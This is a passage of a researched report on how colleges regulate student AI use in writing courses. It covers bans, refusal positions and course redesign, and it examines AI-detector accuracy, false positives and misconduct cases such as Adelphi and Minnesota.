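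The rest probably reflects what instructors think students get from writing, since a chatbot that writes a draft takes over more of the thinking than one that corrects spelling. Students have also had spellcheckers for decades, and few teachers objected.

But the line is hard to draw in practice. Chirikov's categories group revising with drafting, and editing with proofreading, but students may not know where revising stops and editing starts. The student writing about *Antigone* had his best idea while revising. In the experiment with essays on self-driving cars, a model that was supposed to fix only the grammar reversed one of the writer's reasons.

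Academic integrity was the main concern about AI in 63 percent of course materials in spring 2023 and in 49 percent by autumn 2025. Over the same period, the share in which instructors asked students to credit AI rose from 1 to 29 percent, while only 11 percent referred to AI as a learning tool. Many instructors therefore still treat AI mainly as a question of honesty. But a student may learn nothing from having ChatGPT write a draft, even if they credit it.

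Chirikov suspects that bans fade because they are hard to enforce, but doesn't think instructors have given up, since many are adding assignments that expect students to use AI. Some instructors may be dropping bans because of enforcement, and others because they want students to use AI. Evidence from a single university can't show what is typical, but other universities also let instructors decide. At Minnesota, every syllabus has had to include a statement on AI since July 2026, but instructors choose whether to allow it in each course, according to the university's *Syllabus Requirements Policy changes* (2026).

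### Chicago's AI-free courses

Instructors in the University of Chicago's social sciences Core, a group of undergraduate course sequences built around reading and discussion, decided together to ban AI. The Core became "analog" in autumn 2026, according to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026). Students read on paper, discuss without devices and do their assignments without AI. The device ban covers laptops, phones and smartwatches, and there are no recorded lectures, according to ThePrint's *UChicago bans AI, laptops and phones in core social science courses* (2026).

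Instructors have to follow the rules too. Human scholars must write every syllabus, and instructors may use AI in grading only to test it against human grading. Students elsewhere have asked for limits on their teachers' use of AI. Palmer (2026) reports in *New in AI* that by early November, 529 people had signed a petition at Eastern Illinois University objecting to professors using AI as a substitute for learning materials.

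There are exceptions for approved experiments, work with datasets and code, and students who need AI because of a disability. ThePrint also lists citation research. The policy doesn't apply to graduate courses, and the university as a whole leaves AI rules to instructors, according to the Chicago Maroon (2026), the student newspaper. (The law school has its own policy, which moves exams into the classroom, the ABA Journal reports.)

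In the same term, the university gave all its students free access to Claude, including those who have to write essays without AI. The two decisions are compatible in principle. Its president, Paul Alivisatos, wants students to learn to think both with machines and without them, and a spokesperson pointed out that access doesn't make every use permissible.

Chicago students have met their writing requirement through the humanities Core, not the social sciences Core. In autumn 2025, the university asked some humanities Core instructors to volunteer to teach without a writing specialist, the Chicago Maroon reported. The humanities Core has since adapted its classrooms and coursework in response to the technology bans and the arrival of Claude, according to *The Value of the Humanities Is the Human* (Gable, 2026), though that doesn't necessarily make it free of AI. From autumn 2027, however,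 all first-year students will have to take an AI-free writing course run by the new Chicago Center for Writing, Palmer reports.

Jenny Trinitapoli, who heads the undergraduate social sciences division, defended the ban in her memo to instructors. She wrote that students should first learn to read, write and think "without dependence on AI", and that AI has good scholarly uses elsewhere in the curriculum. The Korea Times editorial *Good call, University of Chicago* (2026) praises the policy for the same reason. Another advantage, according to Duke Kunshan's newsletter, is that students get one rule instead of a different one from each instructor.

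The evidence is mixed on whether students should learn to work without AI before they use it. Senior patent lawyers seemed to learn from working with AI while junior ones did not, which suggests that people should acquire the skill first. But the economics students in Berlin gained at least as much when they had an AI tutor from the beginning as when they had to read alone first. A complete ban also stops students from asking AI to explain a difficult reading, a use that seems to have helped students at Middlebury. A department might reasonably accept that loss in return for a rule that everyone can understand.

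A ban's usefulness also depends on the assignment it protects. Rounds (2026), a community college professor, has a standard AI ban in her syllabus, but in *What Can One English Course Actually Teach?* she calls the common arguments for it "cringe". In her course, Literature and Composition, students read literature closely for the first time and also write essays about it. She thinks that is too much for one semester, and would let colleges teach the two separately. She could then assign fewer essays in a course on how poems work, and so worry less about who wrote them.

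### Refusing AI without policing it

Some writing teachers reject AI but also reject policing it. Writing professors Jennifer Sano-Franchini, Megan McIntyre and Maggie Fernandes set out this position in a 2024 online guide, *Refusing GenAI in Writing Studies*. They use "refusal" for the many ways people "consciously and intentionally choose to refuse GenAI use" (quoted in Hult, 2025). In *Giving Voice to Generative AI Refusal in Rhetoric and Writing Studies*, Fernandes and McIntyre explain that they neither police AI in their classrooms nor want to teach students to use it.

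In March 2026 the Conference on College Composition and Communication (CCCC), the largest professional association for college writing teachers, affirmed in a resolution that students and teachers may "refuse to sign up for, prompt, or otherwise use generative AI" in writing classes (*2026 Resolutions*, 2026). CCCC also asks teachers who do use AI to explain why, to get students' consent before putting their work into it, and ideally to offer alternative assignments that don't cut students off from the rest of the class.

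The resolution warns that AI may harm developing writers' learning. It also objects on labour grounds, because AI companies rely on exploited workers and because adjuncts and graduate students have to redesign their courses without enough time or money. Its other concerns are environmental harm, academic freedom, and AI's tendency to make everyone's English more alike. This last concern builds on a 1974 resolution that affirmed students' right to their own dialects.

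Much of this case would hold even if every experiment showed that AI helped students learn, just as people who refuse to buy sweatshop clothes would still refuse if the clothes fit well. But these reasons apply equally to a biology lab or an office, so they don't show that AI is a particular problem for writing. One student's essay also makes almost no difference to the energy AI companies use, so refusal on these grounds, like a boycott, needs many people to join.

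The learning argument is specific to writing, but refusing AI without policing its use does little to protect learning, because students can still have a chatbot write every paper. The policy mainly helps students who already want to do the work themselves and teachers whose colleges are pressing them to adopt AI.

Refusal can also conflict with the academic freedom that the resolution invokes. If instructors may choose the technologies for their courses, some will choose AI, and a student's right to refuse it then limits that choice. *Another CCCC, Another Rejection of AI* (2026), a blog post by a writing instructor, describes an assignment in which students make podcasts with ElevenLabs, an AI audio tool. The instructor could design an alternative for a small class but doubts that this would work in a large one. Registrars could solve the problem by marking which courses use AI. It is harder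 to answer the instructor's other objection, that adjuncts who can easily lose their jobs cannot safely refuse when their university requires them to teach AI.

AI use is also becoming harder to define. In 2024, a joint task force of CCCC and the Modern Language Association noted that companies were building AI into search, email and word processing, and called for AI literacy (MLA-CCCC Joint Task Force's *Building Culture for Gen AI Literacy*). A student who refuses to open ChatGPT may still get AI suggestions in her word processor.

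Some arguments for refusing AI have weakened as chatbots have improved. In 2025 Sano-Franchini listed invented citations among chatbots' lasting failures and said she didn't believe ChatGPT would ever get such things right, according to Writing Commons' *Why Writing Studies Should Lead—Not Resist—the GenAI Revolution*. Chatbots can now cite real sources. Her concern about linguistic diversity has held up better, since AI suggestions made texts more alike in the experiment with Indian and American writers.

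Sample wording in the American Association of University Professors' *Example Syllabus Language on AI Use* (2026) is harsher. Instructors who adopt it tell students that generative AI is "bad at writing" and that reducing their skills to what it provides is "embarrassing for you." The CCCC resolution asks teachers not to punish students for using AI, and shaming them seems to go against its spirit.

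### The end of the college composition association

CCCC lost its charter less than five months after the resolution, when the executive committee of the National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE) voted on July 24, 2026, to dissolve it. CCCC had existed since 1949 as part of NCTE, most of whose members teach in schools.

*How NCTE Effectively Shut Down AI Resistance, Before Shutting Down CCCC* (Sano-Franchini, Adisa and colleagues, 2026) links the decision to a dispute over AI. Its four authors, including McIntyre and Fernandes, served on an 11-member CCCC committee on generative AI that was announced in June 2025. The committee drafted a primer for student writers and guidelines for teachers on plagiarism and academic integrity. Both documents stressed that students and teachers should be able to opt out of AI. The authors report almost a year of "delays, challenges and attempts to undermine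 our work" by NCTE's leaders. They also note that, two days before the vote, NCTE reportedly told CCCC officers that the association's "culture" threatened NCTE's nonprofit status. NCTE has not publicly explained that remark.

In its message to members, NCTE gave three reasons for the decision: CCCC's finances, declining participation and governance problems. In August, NCTE's president, Antero Garcia, said that CCCC had been a concern since he joined the leadership in 2023. Three CCCC task forces had considered the association's future since 2019, but none led to approved recommendations that would have significantly changed its direction, according to NCTE's *CCCC Transition Team Previous Updates* (2026). NCTE also says that CCCC turned down offers of support and had talked on and off for decades about leaving.

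The financial explanation has some outside support. In the blog post *NCTE to CCCC*, Krause (2026), a writing professor, cites an anonymous source in a position to know who said the decision was entirely about money, not politics. Krause isn't fully convinced. He estimates that attendance at CCCC's annual convention has fallen from about 5,000 to 2,500 since the 1990s and early 2000s, but that NCTE's membership has also halved, from about 50,000 to 25,000. If both figures are right, declining participation can't be the whole reason for closing one and keeping the other.

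The committee members' account is good evidence that they faced delays, but not that AI caused the dissolution. The first task force on CCCC's future predates ChatGPT by about three years, so the association clearly had other problems. The AI dispute may still have made a bad relationship worse, and NCTE could have obstructed the two documents even if the documents had nothing to do with the July vote. It would help if NCTE were more open about the "culture" remark.

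NCTE has since decided to hold the 2027 convention anyway and is developing resources on AI literacy for college writing courses. Its emphasis there seems different from the right to refuse, but teachers can explain how AI works without requiring anyone to use it.

### Redesigning the work

John Warner, who has taught college writing and writes a column for Inside Higher Ed, thinks colleges are wrong to start by asking how to stop cheating. He has long argued that schools assign imitations of writing, such as the five-paragraph essay, which students can complete without having anything to say. He wants teachers to design assignments around the student's experience as a writer, which includes choosing something to say to a reader who might care and working out how to say it.

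Warner (2026) argues in *What (if Anything) Do We Value About Teaching Writing?* that colleges need to agree on what they value about writing before they make policies or buy software. After well over a hundred talks and workshops, he reports that the institutions making the most progress are those where students, instructors and administrators work on the problem together. He is encouraged that when Princeton announced free ChatGPT subscriptions, many students objected in the student newspaper that they wanted to learn.

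Warner's approach addresses a cause of students delegating their writing to AI that bans do not. In the model that Contractor and Reyes use to explain the Middlebury results, students who care less about learning the subject are more likely to have AI write the essay. An assignment that gives them a reason to care should therefore reduce delegation, even when no one checks for AI use.

His claim that "everyone's interests are aligned" is too hopeful, though. Students want to learn, but they also want good grades and enough sleep, and a student who cares about an essay on Monday may still paste in one from ChatGPT on Thursday night. Students who write to the newspaper about free ChatGPT are also unlikely to be typical of those in a required course. Warner himself says that high school teachers often like his methods but can't use them because of school accountability systems. Colleges have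 a similar problem when one adjunct teaches several sections and has little time to design assignments or respond to drafts.

### Teaching with AI

Other instructors bring AI into their courses. In a Writing Commons essay, writing professors accept many of the refusers' concerns but argue that resistance alone is "neither realistic nor sustainable", because most students and office workers already use AI. They want writing teachers to show students how to use AI critically while keeping their own voice. The essay is less persuasive because it sorts some critics' arguments under headings named for stages of grief, such as "denial", "anger" and "depression".

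Megumu Tamura, who teaches Japanese at the University of Pennsylvania, uses AI to brainstorm, create visuals and help students find suitable reading (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2026). These uses leave the reading and writing to the students. Georgetown's first-year writing program, in its *Principles of Critical AI Literacy*, encourages instructors to consider activities in which students use AI and reflect on it, and recommends offering an alternative to anyone with a privacy or ethical objection. This is close to what the CCCC resolution calls for, so teachers on opposite sides of the argument could run similar classes.

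People's use of AI at work isn't enough reason to teach it in first-year composition. The course lasts only one or two semesters, nearly all students already use AI without lessons, and the tools change quickly. Students often lack the judgement to tell whether a chatbot's paragraph is any good. Rod Naquin, a Louisiana high school English teacher quoted in Duke Kunshan's newsletter, says, "Using AI well for writing requires knowing how to write." Some of the New Zealand students who rewrote ChatGPT drafts had trouble judging them because they didn't know enough about the topic.

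Naquin also describes making a mistake by giving students AI feedback before his own. The comments were accurate, but they felt hollow to students until a person had responded. If other classes react the same way, an instructor who saves time by having AI read the first draft may find that students ignore its advice.

### Students who need AI to take part

Bans affect some students more than others. Webb-Davies, the writer who can now develop ideas by dictating and with AI's help, objects that strict rules assume everyone thinks through writing in the same way. Chicago exempts students with disabilities, which partly answers the objection. But colleges usually grant such exemptions only to students who can document a disability, and getting a diagnosis can be slow and expensive. A student with an exemption may also want to keep her disability private, which is hard if she has the only laptop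 in the room.

Students writing in a second language usually have no exemption. Berkeley's law school explicitly forbids using AI to translate graded work, or to conceptualise, outline, draft or revise it, ThePrint reports. For a student who reasons well in Korean but slowly in English, such a rule can make a law exam test English rather than legal thinking. But lawyers in California have to write in English, and a student who never practises won't improve.

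Supporters and opponents of AI both cite multilingual students. Supporters point out that AI lets these students have their ideas judged fairly, while opponents point out that it replaces their English with a standard American version. The experiments on how AI changes writers' voices support both sides, and whether the change helps depends on what the student wants and what the course is for. Teachers could also relieve some of the pressure on these students without AI by giving fewer marks for polished English when they aren't teaching it.

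### Dividing up the curriculum

A December 2025 paper from a working group at Penn's Price Lab for Digital Humanities, *High Standards for Critical Reading, Writing and Research in the Age of AI*, proposes a traffic-light system for courses. "Green light" courses would allow broad use of AI, and "red light" courses would prohibit it (The Daily Pennsylvanian, *Penn working group publishes white paper about AI use in classrooms*, 2026). The lab's announcement emphasises the red light courses, describing the paper as a case for new forms of AI-free instruction (Price Lab, *Critical Approaches to AI Working Group Releases Whitepaper*).

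The group warns that AI is leading to "shallower knowledge" and "skill atrophy". Some experiments support the claim about shallower knowledge, though students with AI at Middlebury learned slightly more. The claim about skill atrophy is plausible but still untested.

In the paper's analogy, having AI summarise a reading is "at best" like asking a roommate what it is about, and having ChatGPT write the response is like copying the roommate's work. The analogy fits a student who skips the reading. It works less well for one who has read the text twice and is still confused, because asking a roommate would then be sensible. A red-light course would forbid the chatbot in both cases.

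JD Porter, one of the group's founders, thinks that leaving the problem to individual instructors and students is "not really viable", and wants the university to require some coursework without AI. That would spare an instructor from being the only strict one in the department. Instructors would lose some of the freedom that the CCCC resolution defends, although the university could still let them set the AI rules in other courses.

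The alternative is to set AI rules by task. Teddy Svoronos, who teaches public policy at Harvard, also uses traffic lights, but applies them to tasks within his courses, often giving a red light to those students are there to learn (Harvard Magazine's *Harvard’s New Playbook for Teaching with AI*). This fits the evidence better, because a teacher can let students use a chatbot to explain a reading but not to write the essay. It is also harder for students, who have to remember which rule applies to which part of a paper and can slide from a permitted task to a forbidden one within a single conversation, as the Norwegian pupils did.

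A college could ban AI in some courses and set rules for each task in others. The case for a ban is strongest in first-year composition, because the course teaches most of what AI would do for the student. Rules for each task make more sense in a history or biology course, where the essay is one of several ways to learn the material. The instructor could allow AI for explanations and proofreading but ask students to form and write their own arguments.

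## How are AI bans enforced, and how often are students wrongly accused?

Most AI bans depend on instructors to notice when a student breaks them. An instructor who suspects AI use may run the essay through an AI detector, which estimates whether AI wrote a text, and then ask the student about it. If the student's answers don't settle the matter, the instructor reports the student to an integrity officer or a disciplinary panel, which can order anything from a workshop to expulsion. Students can usually appeal within the university, and a few then sue. Nobody knows how many accused students are innocent, since often only the student knows whether AI wrote the essay.

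An unenforced ban doesn't seem to achieve much. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied applications to a US master's program in public policy. The program had applicants sign a statement that they had not used generative AI, but it never screened their essays. In the 2025 round, 56 percent of applicants submitted at least one essay that a detector classed as mainly AI-written. First-year students may be more careful, because they see the same instructor every week.

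### The Adelphi case

Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi University in New York State in August 2024 and joined a program that gives autistic students extra support. That November he submitted an essay for a World Civilization course after getting help from one of the program's tutors. The judge who later decided his case, Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, sets out what happened next:

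- On November 17, Newby's professor, Micah Oelze, gave the essay a zero.
- On November 20, the two met, and Newby denied that AI had written it. Oelze reported him the same day, citing a score of 100 percent from Turnitin's AI detector. He recommended a three-hour course on academic integrity.
- Newby objected in writing and sent results from two other detectors, which had put the chance of AI authorship at 0 percent.
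- On December 3, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, notified Newby that he had violated the code. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or lose the right to register for courses.
- On December 4, Oelze told Newby that he had expected Lacombe's office to reach its own decision, but that "their system defaults you as responsible unless you contest the claim again." He encouraged Newby to respond.
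- On December 7, Lacombe rejected Newby's appeal, writing that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

According to Newsday, the essay seemed "too advanced" for a first-year student. Newby said its style reflected his disabilities and the tutoring he gets for them.

Newby sued in July 2025. On January 28, 2026, Marber, a state trial judge, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record. New York courts give private universities wide discretion over discipline, so she could consider only whether Adelphi had acted rationally and largely followed its own rules. She found that it had done neither. Oelze's email undermined his own accusation. Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice and had not considered his detector results, and Lacombe had ruled on an appeal against his own decision.

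The ruling does not settle whether detectors are reliable or who wrote the essay. Marber faulted Adelphi for ignoring two scores of 0 percent but did not discuss whether the score of 100 percent was accurate. If Adelphi had held a proper hearing, weighed all three scores and reached the same conclusion, the court might well have let the decision stand.

### A case the university won

In August 2024 Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an exam that allowed class materials but not AI. According to *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026), the four faculty members who graded the exam suspected he had used AI, and one ran the questions through an AI program and got similar answers. Steptoe, a law firm that advises universities, reports that his answers also didn't match his earlier writing and included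 ideas the class had not covered.

Yang had already received a warning over homework he handed in a year earlier, which still contained the instruction "make it more casual, like a foreign student write but no ai," Gizmodo reports. He said at the time that he had used AI only to check his English.

He answered the new accusation with a 35-page denial. The university let him choose between accepting expulsion informally and having a formal hearing. He chose the hearing, where he had an advocate, presented exhibits and questioned witnesses. The panel decided unanimously that he had more likely than not used AI, and expelled him. A vice provost upheld the decision in January 2025, according to a State of Minnesota document. A federal court dismissed one of his lawsuits that October, and the state Court of Appeals ruled for the university on February 2, 2026.

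Yang's penalty was far harsher than Newby's, but the evidence against him was also far stronger, and he had months to answer it. The panel heard about an AI-probability score but relied instead on irrelevant sources in his answers, missing citations, contradictions in his testimony, and the graders' ability to recognise AI writing. Other people can check the first three, but the graders' judgement is weaker evidence because readers are often wrong about who wrote a text. The similarity between his answers and a chatbot's is also ambiguous evidence, since two good answers to the same economics question will overlap.

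Most disputes never reach court. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports that a University of Houston-Downtown student who had received an F over suspected AI use won an appeal within the university. The outcome of an appeal doesn't prove whether a student was guilty. Besides paying lawyers, students who go to court may have to make the accusation public. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) covers a student who is suing the University of Michigan but can't use a pseudonym, so anyone who searches for the student's name may now find the accusation first.

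### How detectors work

When plagiarism software finds a match, an instructor can compare the two texts. An AI detector has no original to find, so it can only estimate from patterns in the wording whether a text is more like AI or human writing.

Many early detectors measured how predictable an essay's words were. They used a language model to calculate the probability of each word, given the words before it, and combined the probabilities into a score called perplexity. Suppose three successive words have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying 2 × 4 × 8 gives 64, and taking the cube root, because there are three words, gives a perplexity of 4. This means the words were as hard to predict, on average, as if each had been chosen from four equally likely words. Less predictable words, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50, have a perplexity of 10. Chatbots tend to choose likely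 words, so low perplexity suggests AI. Some detectors also measured how much sentences varied in rhythm and structure, on the theory that people vary them more.

This method is flawed because people can write predictably too. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) explains that careful writers working in a second language often use fewer words and sentence structures. A detector may therefore mistake a student's plain, correct English for a chatbot's. Detectors can reduce the problem by comparing two probabilities instead of relying on one, for example by checking whether a text is more predictable than others of its kind.

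Most of the leading commercial detectors now use trained classifiers. Developers train a model on a large number of texts known to be human-written or AI-generated, and it learns whatever combination of features distinguishes the two, including features nobody chose. One of these detectors, Pangram, divides a text into segments, gives each a probability, and combines the results into an overall verdict, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). A classifier can be much more accurate than a measure of predictability, but it is also harder for a student to challenge, because its verdict comes with no reasons that either side can examine.

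AI companies could make detection easier by adding a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. That would help only with text from companies that took part.

Every detector labels a text as AI-written when its score passes a set threshold. With a higher threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer honest students but misses more AI-written essays, so a vendor can advertise a low false positive rate partly by letting more AI text through.

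Detector scores are easy to misread. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) notes that "98% AI-generated" could mean the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that looks like AI. Turnitin's percentage estimates that share, so Newby's 100 percent did not measure certainty.

### Accuracy from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, in one of the earliest and best-known tests of AI detectors, Liang and colleagues ran seven of them on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency exam. *Who Wrote This?* reports that the detectors labelled an average of 61.3 percent of the essays as AI-written. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 by at least one. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6 percent. The same detectors were far more accurate on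 essays by American pupils writing in their first language.

These results also suggest that agreement between detectors is weaker evidence than it seems. If the seven had made their mistakes independently, all of them would have misjudged the same essay in about three cases, not 18. An instructor who checks a score with another detector of the same type may just be repeating the error. For the same reason, the two scores of 0 percent that Newby submitted were weaker evidence than two independent results would have been.

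The newest commercial detectors make far fewer mistakes on human writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared several and found that only Pangram could keep its false positive rate to 0.5 percent or less without losing accuracy. On medium-length and long passages, its rates of false positives and missed AI text were both close to zero, according to The Decoder. GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged at most about 1 percent of longer texts. An open-source detector mislabelled up to 78 percent of human texts, according to BFI's 2025 research brief of the same title. The texts were reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés, so the results might be different for student essays.

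Several tests from 2026 used texts closer to academic writing. Isley and colleagues ran two detectors on application essays of 250 to 500 words written before ChatGPT, when hardly anyone could have used AI. Epoch AI, a research group, tested three detectors on 495 human passages from blogs, fiction and science. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) used 5,000 scientific abstracts. *Style as a Confound* (2026) used academic texts by non-native writers from 2018 to 2022.

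| Test | Detector | Human writing wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Isley and colleagues | GPTZero | 0.8% of applicants |
| Isley and colleagues | Pangram | 0.3% of applicants |
| Epoch AI | Pangram and GPTZero | None of 495 passages |
| Epoch AI | Originality.ai | 3.8% of passages |
| *Large Language Model Turnover* | Pangram | 0.02% of abstracts |
| *Style as a Confound* | Various | Under 1% to nearly 100% of texts |

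The first two rows count applicants with at least one flagged essay. Each applicant wrote five or more, so the rate per essay was lower still. Isley and colleagues found no sign that the detectors made more mistakes about international applicants or people who had taken an English test. Because there were so few mistakes, they could have missed a moderate difference, but not a gap like the one in 2023.

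Some detectors still flag most essays by non-native speakers, though this is no longer true of detectors in general. In *Style as a Confound*, detectors that relied on word predictability mislabelled most texts, while more conservative ones that compared probabilities produced almost no false positives. An instructor who uses the first free detector in the search results may not know which kind it is.

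Turnitin, whose score started the Adelphi case, is harder to judge because it declined to make its detector available for Bloomberg's tests. The company reports a false positive rate below 1 percent for whole documents and below 4 percent for single sentences, according to *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026). Pangram, a rival, quotes a more precise Turnitin figure of 0.51 percent and claims 0.004 percent for itself on its web page *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*. Do cites a study of 160 real student assignments that found no false positives, though a sample that small can't rule out a rate of nearly 2 percent.

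The newer tests of detectors mostly use writing from before ChatGPT, so that researchers can be sure people wrote it. But students who have read chatbot prose every day for three years may have picked up some of its habits, and a detector could then mislabel their work more often than it mislabels student writing from 2021. This is hard to check without watching students write.

### Edited and mixed texts

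Much student writing now mixes human and AI work. A student may write a draft and have a chatbot fix the grammar, or paste in two AI paragraphs and rewrite them. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) notes that most detectors struggle with essays that people and AI produce together.

Some of the difficulty comes from the detectors' labels. GPTZero's category "AI written" includes text that a person wrote and AI rewrote. If a student drafts her own argument and asks a chatbot to improve the prose, the label may be correct, but an instructor may wrongly take it to mean that she did no work. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) compares a student who gets AI assistance with one who has AI produce a full draft without doing any analysis himself, and reports that commercial detectors often flag both at high rates.

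Whether editing with AI counts as cheating depends on the course. In the Texas syllabi that Chirikov studied, policies that mentioned revising usually forbade using AI for it, while those that mentioned proofreading seldom did. Instructors can't use a detector to determine whether a student used AI to revise or to proofread. Jabarian, a native French speaker who uses AI to catch his grammar mistakes, told Tech & Learning that he should "absolutely not" be punished for it.

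Detectors also often miss AI-rewritten text. *Large Language Model Turnover* found that the detector Pangram labelled as fully human 45 percent of AI-rewritten abstracts in the health sciences, 33 percent in the life sciences, 31 percent in the physical sciences and 27 percent in the social sciences. The rate depended heavily on which version of a language model did the rewriting. Pangram wrongly flagged only one human abstract in 5,000, so its "AI" label is much stronger evidence than its "human" label, and a student can't prove her innocence with a clean score. Detectors miss even more AI text when students deliberately disguise it.

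Two good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* compares Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, 500 that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 it had labelled human. GPTZero classed 108 of the first group as human and ten of the second as AI or mixed. We can't say which detector was right without knowing who wrote the articles. But whether a student is accused could depend on which detector the instructor uses.

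Isley and colleagues found that GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose about tenfold when they counted its mixed and lower-confidence labels as AI use. They left those labels out of their main analysis. An instructor who accuses a student because of a "mixed" or "possibly AI" label is using a much less accurate test than the one the vendor advertises.

### How the number of cheaters changes the odds

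A detector with a false positive rate of 1 percent flags 1 percent of the essays that students wrote themselves. The share of accused students who are innocent is a different figure, which also depends on how many essays AI wrote.

Suppose that students submit 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 200, and that a detector flags 90 percent of those, or 180. If its false positive rate is 1 percent, it also flags eight of the 800 essays written by students, for a total of 188. If the rate is 5 percent, it flags 40 of the students' own essays, for a total of 220. If AI wrote only 50 of the 1,000 essays, the detector with the 5 percent rate would flag 45 of those and about 48 written by students, so slightly more than half of the flagged essays would be false positives.

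| AI-written essays | False positive rate | AI-written essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 of 1,000 | 1% | 180 | 8 | 4% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 5% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 1% | 45 | 9 or 10 | 17% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 5% | 45 | 47 or 48 | 51% |

The detector is equally good in the first and third rows, but a flagged student in the third is about four times as likely to be innocent. A detector therefore does the most harm, relative to its usefulness, in classes where the fewest students cheat. Its scores are less trustworthy in a small honors seminar whose students chose the topic than in a large required course.

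Universities often decide misconduct cases on whether a violation is more likely than not, the standard in both the Adelphi code and the Minnesota hearing. A flag alone would not meet that standard in the last row, because slightly more than half of the flagged students did nothing wrong. It would easily meet the standard in the first row, but eight honest students would still face a charge. An instructor usually can't tell which row describes the class, because surveys give only rough estimates of how many students paste in AI text, and the rate surely differs between courses.

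These risks also build up over a degree. If errors are random, a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate has about a one in three chance of wrongly flagging at least one of 40 essays by the same student. At the 0.02 percent rate that Pangram achieved on scientific abstracts, the chance would be under 1 percent. But errors probably aren't random. If a detector tends to flag a certain style, it will repeatedly flag the few students who write that way, and they may look like repeat offenders.

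### What readers can tell without a detector

Instructors who don't use detection software may still suspect AI use because of an invented source, a style that doesn't match the student's work in class, or prose that sounds like a chatbot. Suspicions based on how the prose sounds are the easiest to test, and the best recent test used admissions officers rather than teachers.

Isley and colleagues had five staff members each read up to 100 application essays and rate how likely each was to be AI-written on a six-point scale. GPTZero had classified half of the essays as AI-written. The staff's AUC, the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen AI essay as more suspicious than a randomly chosen human one, was 0.70. Guessing would score 0.5. About 32 percent of the essays that staff put on the AI side of the scale were not AI-written. One staff member gave nearly every essay the same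 rating.

Half the essays in that test were AI-written, which makes the readers' suspicions look more reliable than they would be if fewer were. If a fifth had been AI-written, as in the first example above, about one in three of the essays that equally skilled readers suspected would have been AI-written. If one in 20 had been, the figure would have been about one in ten. These figures are rough, partly because the researchers treated GPTZero's labels as correct. Instructors may also do better than admissions staff, since they know the student and have seen other work. But that knowledge can also mislead them, as when an essay seems "too advanced" for a student who has been working with a tutor.

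Readers can also penalise a student without accusing her of using AI. The admissions staff gave lower quality ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after Isley and colleagues adjusted for measured quality and for whether AI had written them. If instructors do the same, an honest student who writes like a chatbot may get a B for work that deserved an A, with no accusation to appeal.

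### Dropping detectors or keeping them

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023 because it judged the tool too unreliable to use. The university had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin the year before, and the company then put the detector's false positive rate at about 1 percent. Do reports that this implied about 750 false flags a year. Several other US universities made similar decisions around that time. OpenAI also withdrew its own detector because it was not accurate enough, despite the company's advantage in recognising text from its own models. The headline of AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) suggests that universities have continued to move away from these tools.

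Vanderbilt's calculation was reasonable in 2023, but the number of false flags depends on the detector. At Turnitin's more recent rate of 0.51 percent, 75,000 honest papers would produce about 380 false flags. At 0.02 percent, they would produce 15. Even 15 would matter to the students concerned, and the lower rate comes from scientific abstracts rather than student papers. Still, a university that rejected detectors because of the 2023 numbers has reason to reconsider.

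People who want to keep detectors mostly agree that a score alone should never be enough to convict a student. Steptoe advises universities to treat a flag as a reason to follow up with the student, and to let the student challenge the detector's reliability at the hearing. Do, who runs an education technology company, wants universities to publish the false positive rate they assume and compare it with how many submissions and international students they have. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* argues for training and responsible use instead of a ban on detectors, and for leaving decisions about them to the institution rather than each instructor. Leaving these decisions to the institution would at least stop instructors from choosing a bad free detector or setting their own threshold.

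The best reason to keep a good detector is that instructors will suspect students with or without one, and their unaided judgment is often worse. In the admissions study, readers were far less accurate than commercial detectors. A detector can also clear up some suspicions. Suppose AI wrote a fifth of the essays in a class, and an instructor who is as good at spotting them as the admissions staff checks only the essays that seem suspicious. If the detector has a 5 percent false positive rate, roughly 10 percent of the essays it flags would be students' own work, compared with 18 percent if the instructor had checked every essay.

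That improvement depends on the instructor and the software reacting to different features of the writing. If both react to unusually smooth and regular prose, the score adds little evidence, though it will look like independent confirmation. Nonexistent sources, the student's drafts, or a conversation in which the student explains the argument would add more.

Calling a detector score one piece of evidence also means little if nobody looks for other evidence. Adelphi upheld its finding against Newby even though the professor recommended that he contest it. Minnesota's panel still had a case without the AI score. Before charging a student, a university could ask what evidence would remain if the instructor had never run the detector.

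## Can courses make students do their own thinking without relying on detectors?

An instructor who wants students to write their own essays can tell them not to use AI, or can change the assignment so that a chatbot can't easily do it for them. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call the first a discursive change and the second a structural change. A discursive change is an instruction that students can ignore, such as a line in the syllabus forbidding AI drafts. A structural change alters how the task works, for example by having students write the essay in class.

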